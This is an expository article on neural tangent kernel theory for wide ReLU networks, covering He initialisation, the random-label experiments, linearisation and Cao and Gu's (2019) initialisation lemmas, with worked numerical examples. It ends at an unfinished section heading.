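# Neural tangent kernel theory of overparameterised networks and the Cao and Gu (2019) initialisation bounds

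## Wide networks, random initialisation and the two Cao and Gu papers

Neural tangent kernel theory describes neural networks with very many neurons in each layer. Its central claim is that such a network, when trained by gradient descent from random initial weights, behaves almost like a linear model, which is a weighted sum of fixed features. Here the features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights at the start of training. Mathematicians understand linear models well, so this approximation makes hard questions about neural networks easier to answer. Jacot and colleagues proposed the kernel in 2018 for networks whose width tends to infinity.

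Real networks have finite width, so a proof about one has to establish what the network looks like at random initialisation and how far training can move the weights before the linear approximation fails. Cao and Gu (2019) proved such facts for networks of any depth, as lemmas for a larger theorem in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*. Other authors have since used these lemmas, notably in proofs about bandit algorithms, which learn by choosing actions and observing rewards.

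### The network

A fully connected network takes a list of d numbers, x, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed non-linear function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is σ(z) = max{0, z}, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With four weight matrices, the network that Cao and Gu study is

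f(x) = √m · W₄ σ(W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x))).

The matrix W₁ has m rows and d columns, W₂ and W₃ are m by m, and W₄ is a single row, so the output is one number. The width m is the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The depth L is the number of weight matrices, which is 4 here, although the network has only three hidden layers. The factor √m only sets the scale of the output. Since the middle matrices are square, the number of weights grows with the square of the width and soon exceeds the number of training examples, n. A network with many more parameters than examples is overparameterised.

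### Training, loss and error

The training data are n pairs, each an input xᵢ with its label yᵢ. A loss function measures the mismatch between the output f(xᵢ) and the label. The squared loss is (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))². For two classes with labels +1 and −1, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = yᵢf(xᵢ) is positive when the output has the right sign. This loss is about 0.05 at z = 3, 0.69 at z = 0 and 3.05 at z = −3. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient never reach zero, whereas the squared loss and its gradient are zero when the output equals the label.

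Gradient descent computes the derivative of the average loss over all n examples with respect to every weight, multiplies it by a small step size, and subtracts the result from the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with one example, or a small batch, at a time, so each step takes far less computation. Cao and Gu analyse the simplest form of SGD, which takes n steps, uses each example once, and outputs one of the weight settings it reached along the way, chosen uniformly at random. Practitioners instead run through the same data many times and usually keep the last weights.

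The training error is the fraction of training examples that the network misclassifies. The test error is the probability that it misclassifies a new example from the same source, which experimenters estimate on held-out data. In *Learning Theory from First Principles*, Bach (2025) calls the corresponding quantities for any loss the empirical risk and the expected risk. A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on the error on new data. Cross-entropy is useful in such proofs because it is always at least 1/4 on a misclassified example, so the error rate is at most four times the average cross-entropy.

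### He initialisation

Gradient descent usually starts from random weights. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) introduced what is now called He initialisation, which sets every bias (a constant added to a neuron's input) to zero and draws every weight independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2/n_in, where n_in is the number of connections into the neuron. With 512 connections, the standard deviation is 1/16. The factor of 2 compensates for the half of the signal that ReLU removes on average, so that signals neither vanish nor explode with depth.

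He initialisation matters most in very deep networks. He and colleagues compared it with the older "Xavier" initialisation, which has variance 1/n_in. A 22-layer network learned with either, though its error began to fall earlier with He initialisation. At 30 layers, the Xavier network stalled and the He network converged. On a 14-layer model the final errors were almost the same, 33.82% against 33.90%, so the benefit lies in getting training to start rather than in final accuracy.

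Cao and Gu use the recipe with two changes. They draw the entries of every hidden matrix with variance 2/m, including the first, where each neuron has d incoming connections rather than m. He and colleagues also derive this variant, which counts a layer's outgoing connections. The entries of the last row have variance 1/m, because no ReLU follows it. Cao and Gu's network has no biases, and they assume that every input has length 1.

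### Networks that fit random labels

Much of this theory builds on an observation from an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. Random labels carry no information about the images, so the networks could only memorise them. The results below are for training without weight decay or altered copies of the images, two standard ways of limiting overfitting.

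| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

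All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the real labels. Each network could memorise meaningless labels, but when trained on the real ones, with the same number of parameters, it predicted test images far better than the 10% expected from guessing.

Network size, architecture and training algorithm therefore cannot fully explain test error, since none of them changed between the two runs. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of the richness of a set of functions, is how well the best function in the set can match random signs on average. For networks that can fit random labels it is close to its maximum of 1, and at that value the usual bounds on test error give no information. Regularisation, the collective name for techniques that limit overfitting, does not provide the explanation either. With both regularisation techniques on, Inception reached 89.05% accuracy on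 test images, only about three points more than without them.

The random-label run rules out the idea that the training algorithm reaches only a small, simple part of what the network could express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. If the reachable set were simple in the classical sense, training error would track test error, and random labels would have produced a high training error. Sterkenburg and colleagues also think the puzzle still lacks a satisfactory explanation. Recent proposals hold that training selects a simple function from the many that fit the data. But how simple a single function is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that ties this kind of simplicity to low test error.

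Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the mystery of how neural networks can fit noise and still predict well is overblown. Linear models and Gaussian processes (a classical kernel method) can do the same, and a decades-old bound covers such cases. If we assign every function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error of h exceeds its training error by at most √((log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ)/2n). A function with a short description can have a large weight even in an enormous set, so the size of the set does not by itself weaken the bound. But the description has to be very short, since with 50,000 examples, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires log 1/P(h) to be at most about 1,000, which corresponds to roughly 1,440 bits. Wilson reports that refined versions nevertheless give informative bounds for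 compressed models with billions of parameters.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Wilson's bound is a theorem, but it is tight only when its weights happen to favour the functions that training finds on real data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues want that assumption justified. On either view, a theory of wide networks still has to explain which of the many functions that fit the data gradient descent reaches.

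### Kernels and kernel regression

Neural tangent kernel theory uses an older method, kernel regression. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) of two inputs that equals the inner product of two feature vectors, φ(x) and φ(x′). Kernel regression is linear regression on those features. It solves Kα = y for the coefficients α, where K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and predicts f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ). Bach notes that "kernel regression" is also a name for the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a local averaging method that this theory does not use.

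For inputs that are single numbers, the kernel k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)² has features 1, √2·x and x². Suppose there are two training points, with y = 1 at x = 0 and y = 3 at x = 2. The matrix K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 25), the solution is α = (11/12, 1/12), and the prediction is f(x) = 1 + x/3 + x²/3, which passes through both points. So do infinitely many other combinations of these features, including the straight line 1 + x, because two examples cannot determine three weights. Kernel regression yields the one whose feature weights have the smallest squared length, 1.17 against 1.5 for the line, although someone drawing by hand would probably call the line simpler. The choice of features therefore determines which fitting function kernel regression yields.

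Kernels also save computation. For CIFAR-10 images, which are lists of 3,072 numbers, the same kernel has about 4.7 million features, but computing it for two images takes one inner product and a squaring. In the neural tangent kernel, φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to all its weights.

### Probability and order notation

The starting weights are random, so a lemma about them can hold only with high probability. It is usually stated to hold "with probability at least 1 − δ" over the draw of the weights, where the reader chooses the failure rate δ. A smaller δ requires a wider network. One of Cao and Gu's lemmas, on the size of the untrained network's outputs, requires m ≥ K·L·log(nL/δ), where K now stands for a constant. With n = 50,000 examples and L = 4 weight matrices, cutting δ from 1% to 0.1% raises the required width by only about 14%.

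The lemma requires the constant K to be "a large enough absolute constant", meaning a fixed number that does not depend on the other quantities, but gives no value for it. The condition therefore shows how the width must grow with depth and data, but not whether 500 neurons are enough.

Order notation omits such constants. A quantity is O(g) if it is at most some constant times g once the variables are large, and Ω(g) if it is at least some constant times g. A tilde, as in Õ(g), means that logarithmic factors are also omitted. Ignoring logarithms, an error bound of Õ(n^(−1/2)) halves when the amount of data quadruples. The logarithms can be large. For example, a width condition in Cao and Gu's proof contains (log m)³, which is about 330 when the width m is 1,000.

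Cao and Gu call a network "overparameterised" when its width, and not just its parameter count, is much larger than n. The three-layer fully connected network in the table has about 35 parameters for every training image, but its width is 512, about a hundredth of the number of images. None of the fully connected networks in the random-label experiment meets Cao and Gu's definition, so the theorems do not directly apply to the networks that gave rise to the puzzle.

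### Two papers behind one citation

Yuan Cao and Quanquan Gu, both then at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote two papers in 2019 with similar titles, and later authors cite either one as "Cao and Gu (2019)".

The earlier paper covers full gradient descent. It appeared as a preprint in February 2019 under the title *A Generalization Theory of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, and the AAAI conference published it in 2020 as *Generalization Error Bounds of Gradient Descent for Learning Over-Parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*. Its guarantees rest on assumptions about the data distribution. In this paper, τ denotes the radius, which is how far the weights may be from their initial values, and Lemma 5.2 covers near-linearity.

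Cao and Gu posted the later paper, on SGD, as a preprint in May 2019 and published it at NeurIPS the same year. The borrowed lemmas usually come from this paper, where ω is the radius and Lemma 4.1 is the near-linearity result.

The year in a citation does not reliably distinguish the two papers. The SGD paper cites the gradient-descent paper as "Cao and Gu (2020)", while the gradient-descent paper cites the SGD paper as "Cao and Gu (2019a)". Lemma numbers are a better guide. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) credits Lemmas 4.1 and B.3 to "Cao & Gu (2019)", and *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) credits Lemmas 4.4 and B.3 to "Cao and Gu (2019a)". All of these lemmas are in the SGD paper. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2025) still cites plain "Cao and Gu (2019)" for a lemma whose radius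 is ω.

The letter L also changes meaning. It counts hidden layers in the gradient-descent paper and weight matrices in the SGD paper, so a network with one hidden layer has L = 1 in the former and L = 2 in the latter, where L = 1 would mean a linear function. Width conditions in both papers contain the factor L¹², which for this network equals 1 in the gradient-descent paper and 4,096 in the SGD paper. The unstated constants absorb the difference, so neither condition is wrong, but anyone who copies a formula from the gradient-descent paper and lets L count weight matrices needs to replace L with L − 1.

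## The neural tangent kernel and what it claims about training

Many functions can fit a training set, and neural tangent kernel theory identifies the one that gradient descent reaches when a very wide network is trained on the squared loss. That function is the result of kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel, plus a random term left over from the starting weights. The derivation takes a few lines of calculus and uses the assumption that the network is wide only at the end.

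### From gradient descent to a kernel

Collect all the weights of a network into one long list θ, and let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors on the n training examples. Write eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ for the error on example i. The derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is then the sum of the terms eᵢ∇f(xᵢ), where ∇f(xᵢ) lists the derivatives of the output at xᵢ with respect to every weight. Gradient descent takes small steps against this sum. If the step size shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a smooth motion called gradient flow:

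dθ/dt = −(e₁∇f(x₁) + … + eₙ∇f(xₙ)).

As the weights move, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −(e₁K(x, x₁) + … + eₙK(x, xₙ)), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. If the gradients at x and x′ point in nearly the same direction, reducing the error at x′ moves the output at x by a similar amount. If they are perpendicular, the step does not change the output at x.

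The labels do not change, so each training error changes at the same rate as the output. Written for all n errors at once, the equation is

de/dt = −Ke,

where K now stands for the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. This holds at every width. The difficulty is that the gradients depend on the weights, so K changes as the network trains, and the equation has no simple solution. In Cao and Gu's network the factor √m makes the inner products of gradients grow in proportion to m. They therefore divide the kernel by m and use a step size proportional to 1/m, which leads to the same equation.

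### The infinite-width limit

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers' widths go to infinity, the kernel at random initialisation converges to a fixed function of the two inputs. This function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, and the kernel stays equal to it during training. The kernel of an actual network is called the empirical NTK, and its infinite-width limit is called the limiting NTK.

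The kernel is deterministic at initialisation because it sums small random contributions from many neurons. By the law of large numbers, the sum converges to its mean, so two networks with different random weights have the same kernel. Jacot and colleagues prove this one layer at a time.

Their theorem on training also requires the activation function to have a bounded second derivative. This excludes ReLU, although they doubt the condition is strictly necessary and used ReLU in their own experiments. The widths go to infinity one layer after another. The theorem covers training up to a fixed time T, and the size of the errors, added up over that time, must stay bounded. This holds for the squared loss because the errors never grow.

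With K constant, the error equation is linear, and its solution is e(t) = exp(−Kt)e(0). An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set that K only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ. Each pattern shrinks as exp(−λt), independently of the others. The smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix, λ₀, sets the speed of the slowest pattern. If λ₀ is positive, every training error goes to zero, even though the loss is not convex in the weights. For ReLU networks and inputs of length 1, Cao and Gu state that λ₀ is positive as long as no two training inputs are parallel.

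The eigenvalues can differ greatly. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest for 512 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue is almost the same for every image, so it amounts to shifting all outputs together. An error along that pattern halves in about 15 units of time, while an error along the next takes about 640. This is a reason to stop training early, since gradient descent fits the patterns with small eigenvalues last, and these are often the noisier ones.

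To test the prediction, they gave networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 a target that differed from the starting function only along the second pattern. In theory the network function should then move to the target in a straight line, and the wider networks deviated less from that line. The narrower ones also converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a larger step size.

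The output equation also determines what the trained network predicts at a new input x. Let k(x) be the list of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and let f₀ be the network's function at the start. After unlimited training,

f(x) = k(x)·K⁻¹y + f₀(x) − k(x)·K⁻¹y₀,

where y is the list of labels and y₀ the list of starting outputs on the training inputs. The term k(x)·K⁻¹y is kernel regression on the labels. The other two terms cancel at every training input but not elsewhere, so two networks that fit the same data from different random starts disagree on new inputs. Because f₀ has mean zero, the average over many random starts is exactly kernel regression. Arora and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave the first proof that a fully trained network of large but finite width also matches this predictor.

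### Small weight changes and a stable kernel

It may seem odd that a network can learn anything if its kernel, and hence its gradients, hardly change. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, use a small network to show how this works. It has one hidden layer of m neurons, takes a single number x as input, and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · (a₁φ(w₁x) + … + aₘφ(wₘx)),

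where φ is a smooth activation function and every a and w starts as a standard Gaussian draw.

The derivative of the output with respect to one weight wⱼ is aⱼφ′(wⱼx)x/√m, which is of order 1/√m. The squares of the m derivatives add up to a number of order 1, so the gradient has a length of order 1. To change the output by 1, gradient descent therefore has to move the weights a total distance of order 1. It spreads this distance over all the neurons, so each weight moves by only about 1/√m and changes the output by about 1/√m times 1/√m, or 1/m. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error, so these m changes have the same sign and add up to about 1.

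The kernel changes only if the derivatives do. When wⱼ moves by 1/√m, the output's derivative with respect to wⱼ changes by about φ″ · (1/√m) · (1/√m), which is of order 1/m. The length of the gradient's change is the square root of the sum of the squares of these m changes. The squares add up to about 1/m, so the gradient shifts by about 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by roughly 0.01, the output moves by 1, and the gradient changes by about 1%.

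Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show more generally that a model's tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its weights, so a wide network has a nearly constant kernel exactly where its second derivatives are negligible. They also argue that this near-constancy does not come from the scaling, since the network becomes linear in a ball of any fixed radius around its initial weights. The scaling does determine whether training stays in such a ball. If the output is divided by m instead of √m, the gradient is √m times smaller, the weights have to move √m times as far, and the kernel can change.

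Training in which the kernel stays almost constant is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare it to linear response in physics, where a system reacts in proportion to a small push without rearranging its parts.

### The linearised network

If the gradients do not change, the network equals its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights:

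f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the random start. This linearised network is the linear model from the previous section, though it is still a complicated function of x. Its feature weights are the changes θ − θ₀, and kernel regression keeps those as small as possible. Gradient descent on the linearised network therefore ends at the fitting weights that lie closest to the random start.

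*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) proves that a finite network of width m stays close to its linearised version when trained on a fixed training set with squared loss. With probability close to 1, their outputs differ by at most order 1/√m throughout training. The step size must be below 2/(λmin + λmax), where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel matrix. The theorem also assumes a smooth activation function, so it does not cover ReLU. It holds for both the rescaled parameterisation common in NTK papers and the standard one, provided that the step size in the standard one shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

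Their experiments did include ReLU. They trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps, and compared the weights and the kernel before and after. The relative change in the first and last weight matrices shrank like 1/√m, and in the matrices between them like 1/m. The kernel's relative change was closer to 1/m than to the 1/√m that the theorem guarantees. In the one-hidden-layer example, this is because the leading changes in the kernel carry the random signs of the outgoing weights aⱼ, so most of them cancel.

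In another test, a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons learned to separate horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its outputs, its loss and even individual weights stayed close to the values that the linearised equations predicted. The predictions were better with the network's own starting kernel than with the infinite-width kernel. That makes sense, because at finite width m the starting kernel differs from its limit by about 1/√m, which is more than it changes during training.

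Lee and colleagues also trained 100 networks of width 8,192 from different random starts on the same 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' predictions followed the formula for the infinite-width limit throughout training. The spread resembles the uncertainty of a Bayesian model, which starts from a distribution over functions and conditions it on the data. The two coincide when only the last layer is trained, but networks with all layers trained are generally not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model.

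The most demanding test used a wide residual network, a convolutional network with connections that skip layers. It had 1,024 channels per layer and trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images using SGD with momentum. The linearised version again matched it closely in outputs, loss and accuracy. The network's width was far below the number of images, so it was not overparameterised by Cao and Gu's definition. The approximation can therefore hold far outside the conditions of the proofs.

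Lee and colleagues tested the theory under favourable conditions, with step sizes small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation and mostly with the squared loss. In their fully connected networks, the gap between the network and its linear approximation grew with the size of the training set, which they varied from 32 to 4,096 examples, and shrank with width. They cautioned that some layers of modern networks may operate far from the linear regime.

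### The kernel of a ReLU network

The limiting kernel can be computed layer by layer without training or even building a network. For two inputs x and x′ of length 1, Cao and Gu's version tracks two numbers. The number ρₗ is the inner product of the two signals as they enter weight layer l. He initialisation keeps each signal at length 1, so ρₗ is also the cosine of the angle θₗ between them. The number Tₗ accumulates the kernel. Both start at the inner product of the inputs, ρ₁ = T₁ = x · x′, and each further layer updates them by

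ρₗ₊₁ = (sin θₗ + (π − θₗ) cos θₗ)/π,

Tₗ₊₁ = Tₗ · (π − θₗ)/π + ρₗ₊₁.

The new ρ is twice the average product of two ReLU outputs whose Gaussian inputs have correlation ρₗ. The factor (π − θₗ)/π is twice the probability that a neuron is active on both inputs, and it appears because gradients pass back only through active neurons. The kernel of a network with L weight matrices is the average (T_L + ρ_L)/2 because Cao and Gu give the last row of weights a smaller variance, which halves the contribution of every earlier layer but not that of the last.

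Take two inputs 60 degrees apart and L = 2, which means one hidden layer. The starting values are ρ₁ = T₁ = 0.5. A neuron is active on both inputs with probability 1/3, so the factor (π − θ₁)/π is 2/3. The update gives

ρ₂ = 0.866/π + (2/3) · 0.5 ≈ 0.609,

T₂ = 0.5 · (2/3) + 0.609 ≈ 0.942,

and the kernel value is (0.942 + 0.609)/2 ≈ 0.776. Of this, the last layer contributes 0.609 and the hidden weights 0.167. For an input paired with itself the angle is zero, so ρ₂ = 1, T₂ = 2 and the kernel value is 1.5. The kernel matrix therefore has rows (1.5, 0.776) and (0.776, 1.5), and its eigenvalues are 1.5 ± 0.776, or about 2.276 and 0.724.

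The larger eigenvalue corresponds to equal errors and the smaller one to opposite errors. If the outputs start at zero and both labels are +1, the errors fall to about 10% of their initial size by time 1. If the labels are +1 and −1, about 48% remains, because each example's gradient pushes the other output the wrong way. Nearby inputs with different labels are slow to learn, and λ₀ shrinks as the inputs get closer.

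The same matrix gives the final predictions. An input halfway between the two training inputs, at 30 degrees from each, has a kernel value of about 1.242 with both. If both labels are +1, kernel regression predicts 2 · 1.242/2.276 ≈ 1.09 at that input. If the labels are +1 and −1, it predicts zero by symmetry.

Adding a second hidden layer requires one more update. The cosine between the signals rises from 0.609 to 0.684, so deeper layers receive more similar signals for the inputs. The kernel matrix has 2 on the diagonal and about 1.018 off it. In this scaling, the diagonal value is generally (L + 1)/2. Jacot and colleagues use starting weights with half the variance, which makes the ReLU kernel shrink exponentially with depth.

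### Cross-entropy loss

Cao and Gu train with the cross-entropy loss, and there the picture changes. For labels yⱼ of +1 or −1, let pⱼ = 1/(1 + exp(yⱼf(xⱼ))), which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label of example j. Gradient flow now obeys

df(x)/dt = y₁p₁K(x, x₁) + … + yₙpₙK(x, xₙ).

The kernel is the same, but pⱼ is not a linear function of the output, so the equation has no closed-form solution even with K constant. Lee and colleagues solved it numerically. A more serious problem is that pⱼ never reaches zero, so the outputs never stop growing. For a single example with label +1, a constant kernel value of 1.5 and a starting output of zero, the output is about 7.3 at time 1,000 and 14.2 at time 1,000,000.

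If a network's outputs grow without limit, its weights eventually leave any fixed ball around their initial values. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) uses this in a proof by contradiction for ReLU networks. If the empirical kernel stayed near its limit forever, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive, which would force the outputs on the training inputs to infinity. But the kernel must itself grow without bound for the outputs to do so, which contradicts the assumption. So at any finite width, the empirical kernel at some time differs from the limiting one by at least λ₀/(2n²) for some pair of inputs.

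That lower bound does not shrink with width, but it is tiny. With 1,000 examples, it is λ₀ divided by two million. Experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest a much larger effect. In a network of width 500 that learned to tell odd from even MNIST digits, the kernel values kept growing over 100,000 passes through the data. The researchers leave open whether these values tend to infinity.

The result depends on unlimited training. For any fixed training time, the kernel of a wide enough network stays nearly constant. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues already implies this for smooth activations, since each pⱼ is less than 1 and the accumulated error is bounded. Yu and colleagues conclude that NTK theory does not directly apply to classification. This is right in the limit of unlimited training, the limit that gave kernel regression under squared loss, but too strong for training that stops.

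Plenk and colleagues showed two ways to restore the kernel regime for unlimited training. One is to add the penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the vector of initial weights. Gradient flow never increases the total loss, so the penalty never exceeds the initial loss C₀, and the weights stay within a distance √(2C₀/β) of θ₀. This distance does not grow with the width, and a wide network is nearly linear in its weights within a fixed distance of θ₀.

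The other way is label smoothing, a common practice that replaces each label with a target giving every class some probability. With two classes and a target of 95% for the correct one, the best output is log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 instead of infinity. In both cases, Plenk and colleagues proved that the network stays close to its linearised version at all times, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. They assume a smooth activation function and count the step that turns outputs into probabilities as part of the loss. Liu and colleagues had shown that if this step counts as part of the network, the kernel changes even at infinite width.

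With smoothed labels and no penalty, the final predictor is given by the kernel regression formula from the squared loss, with the finite outputs such as 2.94 in place of the labels. With the penalty, it is instead the solution of a kernel logistic regression, which balances the cross-entropy against the distance from the starting function and has to be solved numerically.

Plenk and colleagues repeated the odd-or-even experiment on MNIST. With ordinary labels, the kernel diverged, as before. With label smoothing, it converged, but only after moving noticeably from its starting value. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it stayed almost constant, even though the network was not especially wide. Cao and Gu's theorem holds without label smoothing or the penalty because their algorithm stops after n small steps, long before the outputs can diverge.

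## Signals, gradients and the kernel at random initialisation

The kernel argument requires the network's kernel to be close to its infinite-width limit before training begins. The width needed for this depends mainly on depth, because each layer adds a little randomness to the signal that accumulates through the network.

### The length of a signal through ReLU layers

Let h be the signal that enters a layer, and write ‖h‖ for its length. Neuron j computes a weighted sum of the entries of h, and its weights are independent Gaussians of variance 2/m. The sum is therefore Gaussian with mean zero and variance 2‖h‖²/m, which is the same as ‖h‖√(2/m) times a standard Gaussian number zⱼ. After the ReLU, the outgoing signal h′ has squared length

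‖h′‖² = ‖h‖² · (2/m) · (max{0, z₁}² + … + max{0, zₘ}²).

The square of a standard Gaussian is 1 on average, and ReLU keeps it half of the time, so each term in the bracket has mean 1/2. The bracket has mean m/2, which the factor 2/m from He initialisation scales to 1. With the Xavier variance of 1/m, each layer would halve the expected squared length, and about a billionth of it would remain after 30 layers.

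The factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. The fourth power of a standard Gaussian z has mean 3, so max{0, z}⁴ has mean 3/2, and max{0, z}² has variance 3/2 − 1/4 = 5/4. The factor is the sum of m independent copies of max{0, z}², multiplied by 2/m, so its variance is (4/m²) · m · (5/4) = 5/m. Of this, 4/m comes from the random sizes of the sums in the active neurons, and 1/m from the random number of active neurons.

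The distribution of this factor does not depend on h, so the factors of successive layers are independent, and the logarithm of their product is a sum of independent terms. For large m, the logarithm of one factor has mean about −5/(2m) and variance about 5/m. A network with L weight matrices has L − 1 ReLU layers, which the estimates below round up to L. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has mean about −5L/(2m) and variance about 5L/m.

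With m = 1,000 and an input of length 1, the variance at L = 5 is 0.025, and the signal's final length is typically within about 8% of the original. At L = 100 the variance is 0.5. The median length is then 0.88, and in about a third of random draws the length is below 0.62 or above 1.26. The expected squared length is still exactly 1, because a few very long signals offset the many short ones. A network of depth 100 would need 20,000 neurons per layer to have as little spread as a network of depth 5 with 1,000.

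### Bounds for a whole training set

The proofs need bounds on the hidden signals that hold for every example in every layer at once. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) proved such bounds in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*. In the version of their lemma that Cao and Gu quote, all hidden signals of all n training examples have length between 3/4 and 5/4, except with probability O(nL)·exp(−Ω(m/L)).

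The calculation above explains both parts of that probability. The length leaves the range only if its logarithm moves by at least 0.22. The variance of the logarithm is at most about 5L/(4m), and a Gaussian with that variance moves that far with probability roughly exp(−0.02·m/L). There are fewer than nL combinations of example and layer, and the chance that any of them fails is at most the sum of their separate chances.

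With 50,000 examples and a failure rate of 1%, this rough estimate gives a required width of about 4,300 neurons per layer at L = 5 and about 100,000 at L = 100. Summing the failure probabilities over examples is pessimistic, since all examples pass through the same weights and their lengths tend to rise and fall together. But the dependence on m/L is real. If depth and width grow in proportion, the exponential stops shrinking and the lemma guarantees nothing. The variance of 5L/m also stops shrinking in that case.

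Cao and Gu's Lemma 4.4 extends the bound to the output. With the hidden weights fixed, the output f(x) = √m·W_L h is a weighted sum of the entries of the last hidden signal h. The weights in W_L have variance 1/m, which cancels the factor √m, so f(x) is Gaussian with mean zero and variance ‖h‖². Each output is therefore of order 1, and the largest of n outputs is of order √log(n/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The lemma's width condition, m ≥ K·L·log(nL/δ), makes the failure probability for the hidden signals smaller than δ/2.

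For 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the Gaussian tail bound implies that every initial output is within about 7.2 of zero, and a thousand times as many examples would raise this limit only to 8.6. Cao and Gu use the lemma in their generalisation proof, where they choose targets large enough to outweigh the untrained network's outputs.

An initial output of order 1 is as large as the labels ±1, and it produces the random term f₀ that makes a trained wide network differ from exact kernel regression. Arora and colleagues make this term negligible by multiplying the network's output by a small constant. Their theorem on trained networks requires a smaller constant when the allowed error is smaller.

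### Gradients and the kernel at finite width

The gradient with respect to the weights of layer l is √m times the outer product of the signal entering the layer and a backward vector, which lists how strongly the output responds to each neuron of the layer. The squared length of an outer product is the product of the squared lengths of its two vectors. The signal has squared length about 1. The backward vector has squared length about 1/2 in a hidden layer, because only the active half of the neurons pass a gradient back, and 1 for the last weight matrix. Dividing the squared gradient lengths by m and summing over the L − 1 hidden layers and the last layer gives (L − 1)/2 + 1 = (L + 1)/2, which is the diagonal value of the limiting kernel.

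Bounding the backward vector for every direction is harder than following one signal. A single ReLU layer can stretch some vector by a factor of 2 or more, so multiplying the worst cases of 100 layers gives more than 10³⁰. Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that the worst directions of successive layers do not line up, and that any number of consecutive layers together stretch a vector by at most a constant times √L. They also showed that two inputs a small distance apart stay at least a constant fraction of that distance apart in every layer. These two results let their theory avoid an exponential dependence on depth.

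For the kernel itself, Arora and colleagues proved the first bound at finite width. Write H = L − 1 for the number of hidden layers. For any two inputs of length at most 1, the empirical NTK at initialisation lies within ε of its limit with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the narrowest hidden layer has at least

C · H¹⁴/ε⁴ · log(H/δ)

neurons for some constant C. Earlier results let the widths go to infinity, one after another or together, and gave no rate. Cao and Gu, who relied on such a result, point out that their kernel-based error bound therefore names no width, and that the rate of Arora and colleagues could supply one.

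The rate is very pessimistic. Halving the error multiplies the required width by 16, and doubling the number of hidden layers multiplies it by 16,384. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) gives a much smaller width requirement. For ReLU, a width of order H²/ε², up to logarithms, keeps the kernel within (H + 1)ε of its limit. This is a relative error of ε for an input paired with itself, because the limiting kernel is then H + 1 in the paper's scaling. The 1/ε² factor agrees with the error of about 1/√m that Lee and colleagues found for the starting kernel. For smoother activations of the form max{0, z}ˢ with s at least 2, the width condition contains a factor that grows exponentially with depth.

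Each of these statements concerns one pair of inputs, but a training proof requires the whole n-by-n matrix to be accurate enough to keep its smallest eigenvalue away from zero.

### When depth is comparable to width

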